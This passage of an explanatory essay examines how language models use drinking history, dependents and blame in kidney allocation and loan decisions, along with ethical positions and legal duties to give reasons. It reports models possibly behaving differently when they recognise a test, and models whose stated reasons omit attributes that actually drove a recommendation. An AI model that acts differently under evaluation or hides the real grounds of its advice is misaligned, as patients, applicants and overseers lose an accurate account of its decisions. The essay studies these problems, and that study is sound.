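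The hip-replacement results also support this explanation, but it is incomplete. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin in two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so in one. Some models evidently avoided using drinking to decide some pairs, even without the assurance. None of the four studies ran the most direct test, which would be to give the same models the same patients with and without the assurance.

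The starkness of the dilemma also affects models' choices. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, the prompt asked about blame and unfairness alongside the allocation, and each conversation covered many similar cases. Asking every question separately reduced random choices from 83% to 64%. The surrounding moral questions had evidently encouraged models to choose randomly, though most responses were still random without them. The notes in Huang's study never raised fairness, and the models' decisions there shifted with the wording.

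Models' use of these attributes may also depend on whether the resource can be divided. A model can give someone it treats as at fault a few hundred dollars less and still give them a substantial sum, but a kidney can only go to one patient.

The models may have split money equally in the obvious tests of race and gender because they recognised that they were being tested. Lukk suggests two other explanations. The prompts may have resembled bias tests in the models' training data, or the models may have correctly given equal treatment to requests that differed only in a name. But if the models were following that principle, the gaps should have stayed just as small in the disguised tests.

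Models recognizing that they are being tested can't easily explain the results on responsibility. Lukk's obvious tests of the cause of need had the same format as those of race and gender, yet the models still gave some people much less because of how their need arose. The models may have learned to be careful about race and gender but not about blame. The kidney cases that produced so many random choices were also an obvious test. Models might be more willing to act on blame in a disguised version, where the patients would also differ in age and waiting time.

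Differences between model generations may explain part of the conflict between the two kidney studies, which had only Llama 3.3 70B in common. They can't explain the contrast between kidneys and money. Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently refused to use smoking to decide who got a kidney, but it gave less money to people who had caused their own problems, as did every other model in Lukk's study. Extended reasoning was switched off for Haiku in both cases, so it doesn't explain the contrast either.

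The effect of greater capability also seems to depend on the resource. The larger models generally followed human ideas of deservingness more closely when sharing money, but were more likely to choose randomly when allocating a kidney.

These results suggest that recent models often don't base recommendations on blame when a case presents it as the only difference between two people, but that blame does affect their recommendations when it is mixed with information about need or likely outcomes, as it usually is in real files. The newest models in the four studies date from spring 2026, so later models may behave differently.

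### Thin evidence on dependents and social worth

Most of the evidence on dependents comes from the older models Dickerson tested, whose answers varied between models and sometimes within the same model. Gibson's study of newer models, described earlier, found that the effect of being a caregiver depended heavily on whether the model had access to its previous answer. These results show that some models use information about dependents, but they don't establish a general preference for or against parents.

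Even fewer studies test for social worth. In one part of their study, Dickerson and colleagues used kidney transplant cases on which people had disagreed in earlier research. Some patients had committed serious crimes, and others differed in how many hours a week they could work after the transplant. Each model answered every question 30 times.

In the models' choices, other considerations often did not outweigh a worse criminal record, whereas many people would accept a worse record in a patient who had children or drank less. The models also gave more weight than people did to working hours and expected years of life gained, and less to waiting time and obesity.

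The models' use of criminal record is better evidence that they judge social worth than their use of working hours, because a criminal record has no obvious bearing on whether a kidney will survive. Working hours could indicate a patient's contribution to the economy, but they could also indicate good health. Several attributes differed at once in the contested cases, so the results are better evidence of the models' priorities than of the size of any one effect.

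None of the four studies tested occupation, education or past service to the community, which the Seattle committee had discussed openly. Lukk's requests did not deliberately include information about past contributions, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* lists social role as a subject for future work. There is therefore little basis for claiming that current models do or don't rank patients by their value to society.

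### How much of the reliance is covert?

Three of the studies show that models relied on morally contested attributes, but they can't show whether the models hid this, because the models gave no reasons to check. Dickerson's models returned only a choice, Lukk's returned only numbers, and Huang's chose from a list of treatments.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* collected models' reasons, but its detailed analysis covers responses that acknowledged responsibility and then chose randomly. Covert reliance would be more likely in the other responses, where a model picked the patient without the harmful habit and might have given a different reason. About 75 of the 450 responses weren't random, and about 50 of those came from GPT-5.4 mini. The paper doesn't report how often these responses cited the habit as the reason for the choice, although all 75 are short enough to read in an afternoon.

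Models may be more likely to rely covertly on blaming language, such as "claims to have stopped drinking", than on an openly stated drinking history. A model that can't reliably remove such language when asked will probably also fail to mention that it affected a recommendation, and readers would have little reason to suspect the word "claims". A hospital could test this by preparing two versions of Candidate A's file, one saying that A stopped drinking and the other that A claims to have stopped. It could then ask the model for a recommendation with reasons for each version and count how often the model mentions the doubt when its choice changes.

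## Should a model leave such attributes out, disclose them or decline?

Suppose the hospital runs these tests and finds that Candidate A's drinking history does lower A's chances. It still has to decide how the model should treat that history. Ethicists and researchers have defended four answers, which would work like this for the two candidates:

| Position | What the model does with Candidates A and B |
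|---|---|
| Exclusion | Ignores the drinking and the children unless they affect medical benefit, finds the patients equal and recommends a lottery |
| Following a rule | Gives the drinking and the children the weight that the hospital's published policy gives them |
| Disclosure | Recommends B and states that the drinking counted against A, so that the doctors can reject that reason |
| Declining | Reports each patient's medical prospects and leaves the choice to the doctors |

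### Leaving the attribute out

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in detail for excluding most social facts. They assess eight ways to choose among patients: by lottery, place in the queue, who is sickest, who is youngest, how many lives the treatment saves, how many years of life it adds, how useful the patient will be to others, and what the patient has already contributed.

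They call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something relevant, and flawed if it includes something irrelevant. They think a good system can combine several insufficient principles but can't include a flawed one. Their system combines youth, prognosis, the number of lives saved and a lottery. It considers a patient's usefulness only in a public health emergency, when it might favour people who make vaccines. They criticise the Seattle committee for favouring wage earners and people with dependents, so A's children would not count. They also leave out rewards for healthy living, which they warn could require slow, intrusive and demeaning inquiries into how patients have lived.

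Candidates A and B are the same age and have the same prospects, so this system would choose between them by lottery. But using a lottery is also a moral position. Persad and colleagues defend it because people of equal moral status have equal claims, and they reject it where patients differ in ways that matter, such as when one would gain 40 years of life and the other four months. Someone who thinks A's children matter will object that the lottery ignores them. A model that recommends choosing at random, as many did in recent kidney tests, should therefore explain its recommendation to users just as much as a model that picks B.

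Persad and colleagues would not accept Hu and Primc's preferred tiebreaker, waiting time. They call queues flawed in practice because wealthy and well-connected people learn about treatments sooner and can join several waiting lists.

Exclusion is also hard to carry out. Deleting the drinking from A's file may leave clues, such as a mention of a support group, and it removes information that might help to predict A's survival, which this position allows the model to use. Telling the model to ignore the drinking may not work either, as Karvonen and Marks's realistic hiring tests showed for race and gender. If the hospital only tells the model not to mention drinking, the history may still affect the recommendation unseen. A hospital that chooses exclusion should therefore retest the model with the new instructions, stating the same prognosis in both versions of each file.

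### Following a rule that people have set

The second position is that the institution using the model should decide. If a hospital or a public body has legitimately chosen to give weight to responsibility or dependents, a model that ignores that policy replaces it with its own view or its developer's.

One argument for counting responsibility comes from luck egalitarians, who hold that society should make up for people's bad luck but not for the results of their free choices. This might justify favouring a lifelong non-drinker over someone whose drinking had destroyed an organ, but it gives little support for choosing B over A, whose kidney failure has no recorded link to drinking. A second argument, based on reciprocity, is that people who looked after their health have reduced the demand for scarce care and deserve something in return. This could count against A whatever caused the kidney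 failure.

The main argument for favouring parents is that their deaths would harm other people. Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, poses a choice between a friendless 70-year-old widower and a 40-year-old mother with three young children, a husband and a career. Many people would save the mother, but the example doesn't separate her being a parent from her age, marriage and career. Persad and colleagues quote Harris as holding that everyone's wish to stay alive deserves equal respect, and that people have a good claim to priority if other people's lives depend on them. A's children would suffer greatly if A died but would presumably survive, so A would probably not qualify on that ground.

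A rule also has to be legitimate. Persad and colleagues argue that the public must be able to understand, discuss and revise an allocation system, and that a system that deliberately conceals its principles may fail this test. They add that a fair procedure doesn't guarantee a just result. Official backing didn't keep the Seattle committee free of bias. Public support for counting dependents is a reason to debate such a rule, but it doesn't authorise a model to apply it.

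Models can follow rules of this kind, though not reliably. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) asked models whom to treat first after a car had injured a thief and a person who had tried to stop the thief. Mistral 7B, a small open model, chose the thief, whose injuries were worse. When the researchers told it to give high weight to moral desert, it chose the other person, citing greater "moral merit". Across six values and four open models, such instructions raised the share of choices matching the requested value from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need to check this.

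A vague rule makes this harder. "Give priority to parents" leaves unclear whether grown children count, or whether three children count for more than one. A points system would resolve both questions, and models may follow explicit weights better, as Claude did in Wu and Xiao's test. But once a rule is that exact, an ordinary program can add up the points, and the hospital needs a language model only to find the facts in the file.

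### The values a model brings by default

Where no rule covers a case, the outcome depends on the model's own tendencies. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) measures these tendencies with 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable options. The paper labels each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards each of four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good fairly). Twelve models answered each question ten times, and 25 US physicians answered once.

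To estimate the weight that each decision-maker gives to the four values, the researchers fitted this formula:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w(A) × Δ(A) + w(B) × Δ(B) + w(N) × Δ(N) + w(J) × Δ(J)

The letters stand for the four values. Each Δ is option 1's score on a value minus option 2's. An option scores +1 if it promotes the value, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it violates the value. Each w is the weight that best fits the choices.

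Suppose option 1 promotes beneficence but violates autonomy, while option 2 promotes autonomy and is neutral on beneficence. Then Δ(B) is 1 and Δ(A) is −2. For a model with a weight of 1 on beneficence and 0.8 on autonomy, the log-odds of choosing option 1 are 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so it chooses option 1 about 35% of the time. If its weight on autonomy were 0.2, it would choose option 1 about 65% of the time.

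In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. Yet their explanations usually discussed values on both sides, so someone who read one explanation could easily think that the model had nearly chosen the other option.

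Most models' overall priorities fell within the range of the individual physicians'. Four outliers, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total priority, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact rankings are less certain than these comparisons, because when other physicians marked the options afresh, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models.

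Chandak and colleagues worry that a hospital relying on one model would apply that model's values to every patient, whereas patients can now get a second opinion from a doctor who thinks differently. One benefit of consistency is that A's chances wouldn't depend on who was on duty. But that consistency is harder to defend if nobody chose the model's values.

Models may also change their recommendations only slightly when told what a person values. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two patient cases, with and without statements of the patient's values, such as preferring quality of life over length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. The models acknowledged the patient's stated values every time, but their ratings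 shifted by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average.

A small shift isn't always a fault. A model that already recommends cautious treatment has little room to become more cautious, and some of the preferences, such as wanting more say in the decision, needn't change the treatment at all. Basu also used only two cases, asked each question once and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice. Still, the results give reason not to assume that a model has applied the hospital's policy on dependents just because its explanation mentions the policy.

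### Labels for a model's values

Supporters of disclosure accept that a contested consideration may enter a recommendation, as long as the person deciding can see and reject it. One way to show it is with a general label, such as the "Values In the Model" labels for medical AI that Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues proposed in *NEJM AI* in 2026. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* gives the example of a man with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Both answers are medically defensible, but the patient can't see the financial interest behind either.

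The developer would supply part of the label by stating whether the system was built to serve a particular viewpoint. The rest would come from testing the system on a library of dilemmas and comparing its choices with those of groups such as patients, clinicians and insurers. The proposal's example is whether to force a feeding tube on a young woman with anorexia. Clinicians split 53% to 47% on whether preventing harm or respecting her autonomy mattered more, and 14 language models also disagreed.

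A single label might not describe a system well in every field. In Basu's study, GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. Developers may also train new models on the test dilemmas, so the library would need regular updates. Asking the model to write its own label isn't an adequate substitute. When Basu had GPT-5.2 describe its default values before and after reading the patient's values, the number of preferences that moved its advice in the expected direction rose only from four to five out of eight.

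Candidate A would learn very little from the four values that Chandak and colleagues measured. A label for a kidney model should be more specific, such as "a history of heavy drinking lowers a patient's chance of being recommended by 15 percentage points when the prognosis is the same". Even that would be an average and might not describe A.

### Must doctors tell patients?

Ethicists also disagree about whether doctors must tell patients when they use medical AI. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) argues against the common view that they must. Frank Ursin and colleagues, who hold that view, write that silence "may amount to a form of deceit".

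Hatherley examines four arguments for a duty to disclose. One is that AI creates risks that patients should be able to accept or refuse. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning, which patients can't use if nobody tells them about the AI. Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that many patients would decide differently if they knew AI was involved. The argument closest to the kidney case is that a system may have values built into it that the patient doesn't share. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, prioritized treatments likely to extend life over those likely to preserve its quality, but some patients would put quality of life first.

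Hatherley replies that built-in values do little harm if the doctor knows what they are and discusses the options with the patient. Textbooks contain values too, and doctors don't have to list the textbooks that influenced them. Hatherley also argues that if a system is too biased or unreliable, the hospital should fix it or stop using it. Requiring disclosure could let hospitals and developers avoid blame by pointing out that the patient had been told.

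The first reply doesn't cover covert reliance, because a doctor can't discuss a value that the model's reasons leave out. The comparison with textbooks is also imperfect, since a doctor can read a textbook's advice and argue with it. Hatherley mainly discusses patients who choose their own treatment with a doctor's help, but Candidate A isn't choosing anything. A needs to know that the drinking counted in order to contest the decision, even if A has no right to refuse the use of AI. The warning about blame still applies, because telling A that the drinking counted doesn't make it fair to count it.

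### Do people reject a bad reason when they see it?

Disclosure protects A only if the doctors reject bad reasons when they see them, but people often follow biased advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among job applicants with or without help from a simulated AI. Those with no AI or a neutral one chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. According to the trade publication HR Dive, people with a moderately biased AI matched its preferences, and people with a severely biased one were only slightly less biased than the AI. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that participants in the study chose the AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

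Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Showing people the reasons for a prediction can make their decisions less fair. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw predictions from a model deliberately trained to be biased, which predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some also saw a chart of how much each fact about the applicant, including gender, had contributed to the prediction.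 They were more likely to call the model unfair, but they accepted fewer women than those who saw only the prediction.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model was biased. Those who had the chart then accepted more women, but the fairness of their decisions did not differ significantly from that of people who had seen neither the chart nor the warning. Some participants treated the model's use of a fact as evidence that the fact was relevant. After learning of the bias, one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

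Unfairness was harder to spot in another version, where the profiles named the applicant's university instead of gender and the model marked down applicants from women's colleges. The chart alone didn't help people notice the unfairness. They became more aware of it once the researchers also disclosed the bias, and some used that information to overrule predictions against women.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In the study, 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias, in an order that varied between participants. On average, the gap between a participant's parole denial rates for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with recommendations and 14 with the chart.

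But each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. Someone who ignored race and tossed a coin for every candidate would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points. The unequal numbers of decisions could therefore explain this whole improvement, although the researchers had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the imbalance wouldn't affect their results. The AI's recommendations also favoured neither race, so the experiment didn't test whether people can correct biased recommendations.

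General warnings about AI error may help more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments with an invented medical diagnosis and concludes that such warnings reduce how much of an AI's bias people adopt.

None of these experiments used a contested attribute. Most people believe gender shouldn't decide a loan, and some still followed the model. Many doctors think drinking should count, so telling them it counted against A might make them more confident in choosing B. To find out, a hospital could show some doctors only the recommendation and others the recommendation with its reason, then compare how often each group overrules the recommendation.

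### Declining to recommend

The last position leaves the moral choice to the transplant team. The model would only forecast how each patient would do after a transplant, and the team would decide what else matters. This fits Hatherley's view that a medical AI should give doctors information and leave the decision to them.

Models don't readily decline to recommend an option. When Chandak and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose one, about 99% of responses still made a recommendation. A hospital that wants only facts therefore has to ask for them explicitly and check that the response doesn't include a recommendation. It should also check whether the model declines more often when a file mentions drinking, because A could then face delays that a non-drinker would not.

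Leaving the choice to doctors doesn't make it impartial either, because they may have the unconscious prejudice against drinkers that the AMA's ethics council suspected. Declining makes it clear who is responsible and allows doctors to disagree, but A might fare no better.

The facts a model supplies can also favour one patient. Persad and colleagues write that "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation". For example, someone has to decide whether the model reports how long the kidney will last or how long the patient will live, and these could favour different people. The wording can favour one patient too. A summary might describe B as "an excellent candidate with no alcohol history" and A as "a former heavy drinker who reports being sober and cares for two children". It recommends neither, but most readers could guess which patient the model would rank first.

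A tester can measure this influence by having the model summarise both versions of A's file, with and without the drinking history. An editor then removes every direct mention of alcohol from the summaries, and doctors who haven't seen the files choose between A and B. If they choose A less often when the summary came from the file with the drinking history, the model's summary has influenced their choice even though the model made no recommendation.

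## What the law and developers' published rules require

A hospital that sets a policy on Candidate A's drinking and children must also check that the law allows it. Anti-discrimination law restricts the use of these two facts only in some settings. Duties to give reasons can apply whatever the attribute, so they may matter more than anti-discrimination law for covert reliance.

### When the law protects drinkers and parents

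Anti-discrimination laws usually list the grounds on which they prohibit discrimination. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. Drinking and dependents aren't on the list. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s Regulation B, issued under the Act, lets a lender consider any other information that it doesn't use to discriminate on a listed ground (*§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*).

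As the CFPB explains in *I want to apply for a mortgage or home equity loan*, a lender may therefore ask how many dependents an applicant has and what they cost, provided it asks without regard to sex, marital status or any other listed ground. But the CFPB also warns there that a lender can't discriminate in a mortgage or home equity loan because of familial status. That protection comes from the Fair Housing Act and covers households with children under 18. Considering the number of children can thus be lawful for an unsecured personal loan but legally risky for a mortgage. The familial-status rule doesn't cover support for an elderly parent in either case.

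A rule about dependents might also disadvantage women more than men. Regulation B used to allow claims based on such unequal effects, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a final rule removed these claims, effective 21 July 2026. Similar claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, and a lender still can't use dependents as a stand-in for sex.

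If discrimination law covers drinking, it does so through disability law. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whose alcohol dependence substantially limits a major life activity, and people with a record of such a condition. Its exclusion for current illegal drug use doesn't apply to alcohol. If A's file records only "drank heavily for ten years", A may or may not be protected, since heavy drinking isn't always dependence. Even if the Act covers A, a hospital can consider individual medical evidence that drinking would endanger the transplant. It would find it much harder to defend a lower ranking based on blame. Great Britain's regulations, however, exclude alcohol addiction itself from the definition of disability.

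### What transplant policy leaves out

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US organ allocation rules, rejected social worth as a criterion in its 2015 ethical principles. The kidney system it introduced in 2014 ranks adults by factors such as waiting time, immune compatibility and expected survival after transplant. The survival estimate uses age, diabetes, time on dialysis and previous transplants, but not drinking or dependents. The system does count one past contribution, giving priority to people who have donated an organ.

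Behaviour matters more at an earlier stage, when each transplant centre decides whom to put on the waiting list. The network's ethics committee has advised that behaviour which caused organ failure shouldn't by itself exclude a patient. Centres can still consider whether a patient's habits threaten the new organ.

A model that preferred B for not drinking, or A for having children, would therefore add a criterion that the national ranking omits. A US hospital has little room to choose between A and B, because the network's computer ranks the candidates for each kidney. A model is more likely to influence whether A joins the list, because the centre has discretion over that decision.

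### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In the leading case on what this phrase means, a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, known as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and disclosed a score indicating very good credit standing, so its account couldn't explain the refusal.

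In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one she had seen, the agency had to explain the difference. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step would be enough, because CK couldn't readily understand either.

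The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A counterfactual pair measures this effect. For example, a lender might tell a person refused a loan that it would have approved the same application with no dependents.

A company that invokes trade secrets must still give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret.

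The right is mainly limited to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If doctors truly weigh the evidence and choose between A and B themselves, the model's recommendation probably falls outside it. A doctor's signature doesn't guarantee this, though. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A model's recommendation might also count as an automated decision if the transplant team almost always follows it.

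The GDPR also restricts automated decisions that use health data, whether or not they discriminate. The number of A's children isn't health data, but a drinking history in a medical file normally would be. A hospital would therefore need safeguards, and either explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest, before letting a model decide alone using that history.

These rules may change. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the European Parliament was still considering a proposal to amend the GDPR.

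### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even if a human makes the final decision. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

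The relevant systems are those in the Act's Annex III, which includes most AI used to assess people's creditworthiness. It also includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential services such as healthcare. A transplant model might qualify on that ground at a public hospital but not at a private one.

Article 86 doesn't contain the GDPR ruling's words "actually applied", so a deployer (the organisation using the system) might argue that a general description is enough. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the Court's standard should also apply to Article 86, because people need the real grounds to recognise a violation and complain. BEUC also relies on wording shared by the two laws, but their wording is less similar than BEUC suggests. The GDPR requires "meaningful information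 about the logic involved", while Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. BEUC wants official guidelines to settle the standard.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 will therefore probably add little to the GDPR in practice. It may be useful mainly where a person makes the final decision, because it is doubtful that the GDPR right applies in those cases.

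It is also unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes 2 August 2026 the general date of application and doesn't postpone Article 86. But it postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities, and doesn't mention explanations in that passage. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 until then. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 itself if they had meant to delay it.

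### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

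The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The notice therefore doesn't have to show whether the lender used a contested attribute to make a prediction or a moral judgment. For example, "number of dependents" could mean that the lender expected higher bills or that it disapproved of large families.

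In 2022 the CFPB applied these rules to AI in a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, which said that lenders couldn't use an opaque algorithm as an excuse for failing to give a reason. A footnote added that lenders who use after-the-fact explanations must be able to check that the explanations are accurate. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and *Withdrawn!*, by America's Credit Unions, lists this circular among them. The duty to give reasons remains, and the Federal Reserve's copy of the *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended in July 2026, still includes the section on notifications.

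| Rule | What the person can obtain | Must it be the actual reason? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | How an automated decision used their data | Yes, in understandable terms | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Unsettled; a general description might be enough | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk classification starts on 2 December 2027 |
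| Regulation B | The principal factors behind a credit refusal | Yes, but not how or why each one counted | In force |

### A loan refused partly because of dependents

Suppose a US applicant with three children asks for an unsecured personal loan. The lender's model recommends refusal and gives the reason as "excessive obligations in relation to income", which the lender copies into its notice. An auditor then changes the number of dependents from three to zero and keeps the stated income, debts and monthly expenses the same. Approvals rise from 35 to 60 per 100 runs.

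The law may allow the lender to consider dependents for this loan, but the notice is probably inaccurate because it omits a principal factor. The mistake is easy to make because Regulation B's sample form has a box for excessive obligations but none for dependents. Under the regulation's instructions, which the 2022 circular quotes, ticking the closest factor on the form isn't enough if the lender used a different one.

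The model's randomness makes "the actual reason" harder to define. It refuses 65 of 100 applications with the dependents included and 40 of 100 with them removed. If having dependents never helps an applicant, 25 of the 65 refusals, or about 38%, would not have happened without them. Nobody can tell whether this applicant's refusal was one of the 25. Regulation B's commentary is written for systems that score each factor, and doesn't explain how to treat a factor that only changes the probability of refusal. An accurate notice could still list dependents among the principal factors.

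A human decision-maker can obscure the reason further. If a person assesses the application, the CFPB's commentary requires the stated reasons to relate to the factors that person "actually reviewed". A loan officer who reads the model's explanation and agrees may sincerely report that the debts were too high, unaware that the dependents influenced the recommendation. If a lender combines scoring with human judgment, the commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage the applicant failed. That would be the model's stage if its recommendation decided the matter, but the commentary doesn't mention language models that write their own reasons.

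The lender must tell the applicant why it refused the application, but it may not know. Asking the model again may not reveal the reason, because stated reasons often omit real influences. The lender could instead test the refused file by running the original and ten edited versions 100 times each. Those 1,100 responses would cost about $2.40 at the average price Arcuschin and colleagues paid. The lender would still have to choose the right ten facts to edit.

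If the loan were a mortgage, an accurate notice could expose the lender to a claim of discrimination against families with children. An unfaithful explanation would then hide a possible legal violation from the applicant, and perhaps from the lender.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, though a model may not follow them. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, models should treat protected groups consistently, so that an answer wouldn't change if one group were swapped for another of the same kind. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids helping a business commit "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics" against users, and lists fairness among the values Claude should weigh.

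Neither document has a specific rule for drinking history or dependents in allocation decisions. Their general commitments to fairness still apply but don't settle whether A's children should count.

Both documents cover honesty about reasons more fully. The Model Spec tells models not to deceive users by deliberately withholding important information, which it calls "lying by omission". A model could unintentionally leave A's drinking out of its reasons without breaking that rule. Anthropic wants Claude's reasoning before an answer to reflect "the true reasoning underlying Claude's behavior". This would cover unintended omissions too, although stating the aim doesn't ensure that Claude meets it.

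OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes medical or credit decisions without human review. Such review could catch a bad recommendation. But in Europe, if the reviewer exercises real judgment, the decision could fall outside the GDPR's right to an explanation, even though the model's hidden reason may have influenced the reviewer.

Both companies allow their models to decline a request, as long as they do so openly. Anthropic's constitution doesn't require Claude to say why it declines, so if A's drinking led Claude to refuse to compare the two patients, Claude wouldn't have to mention the drinking.
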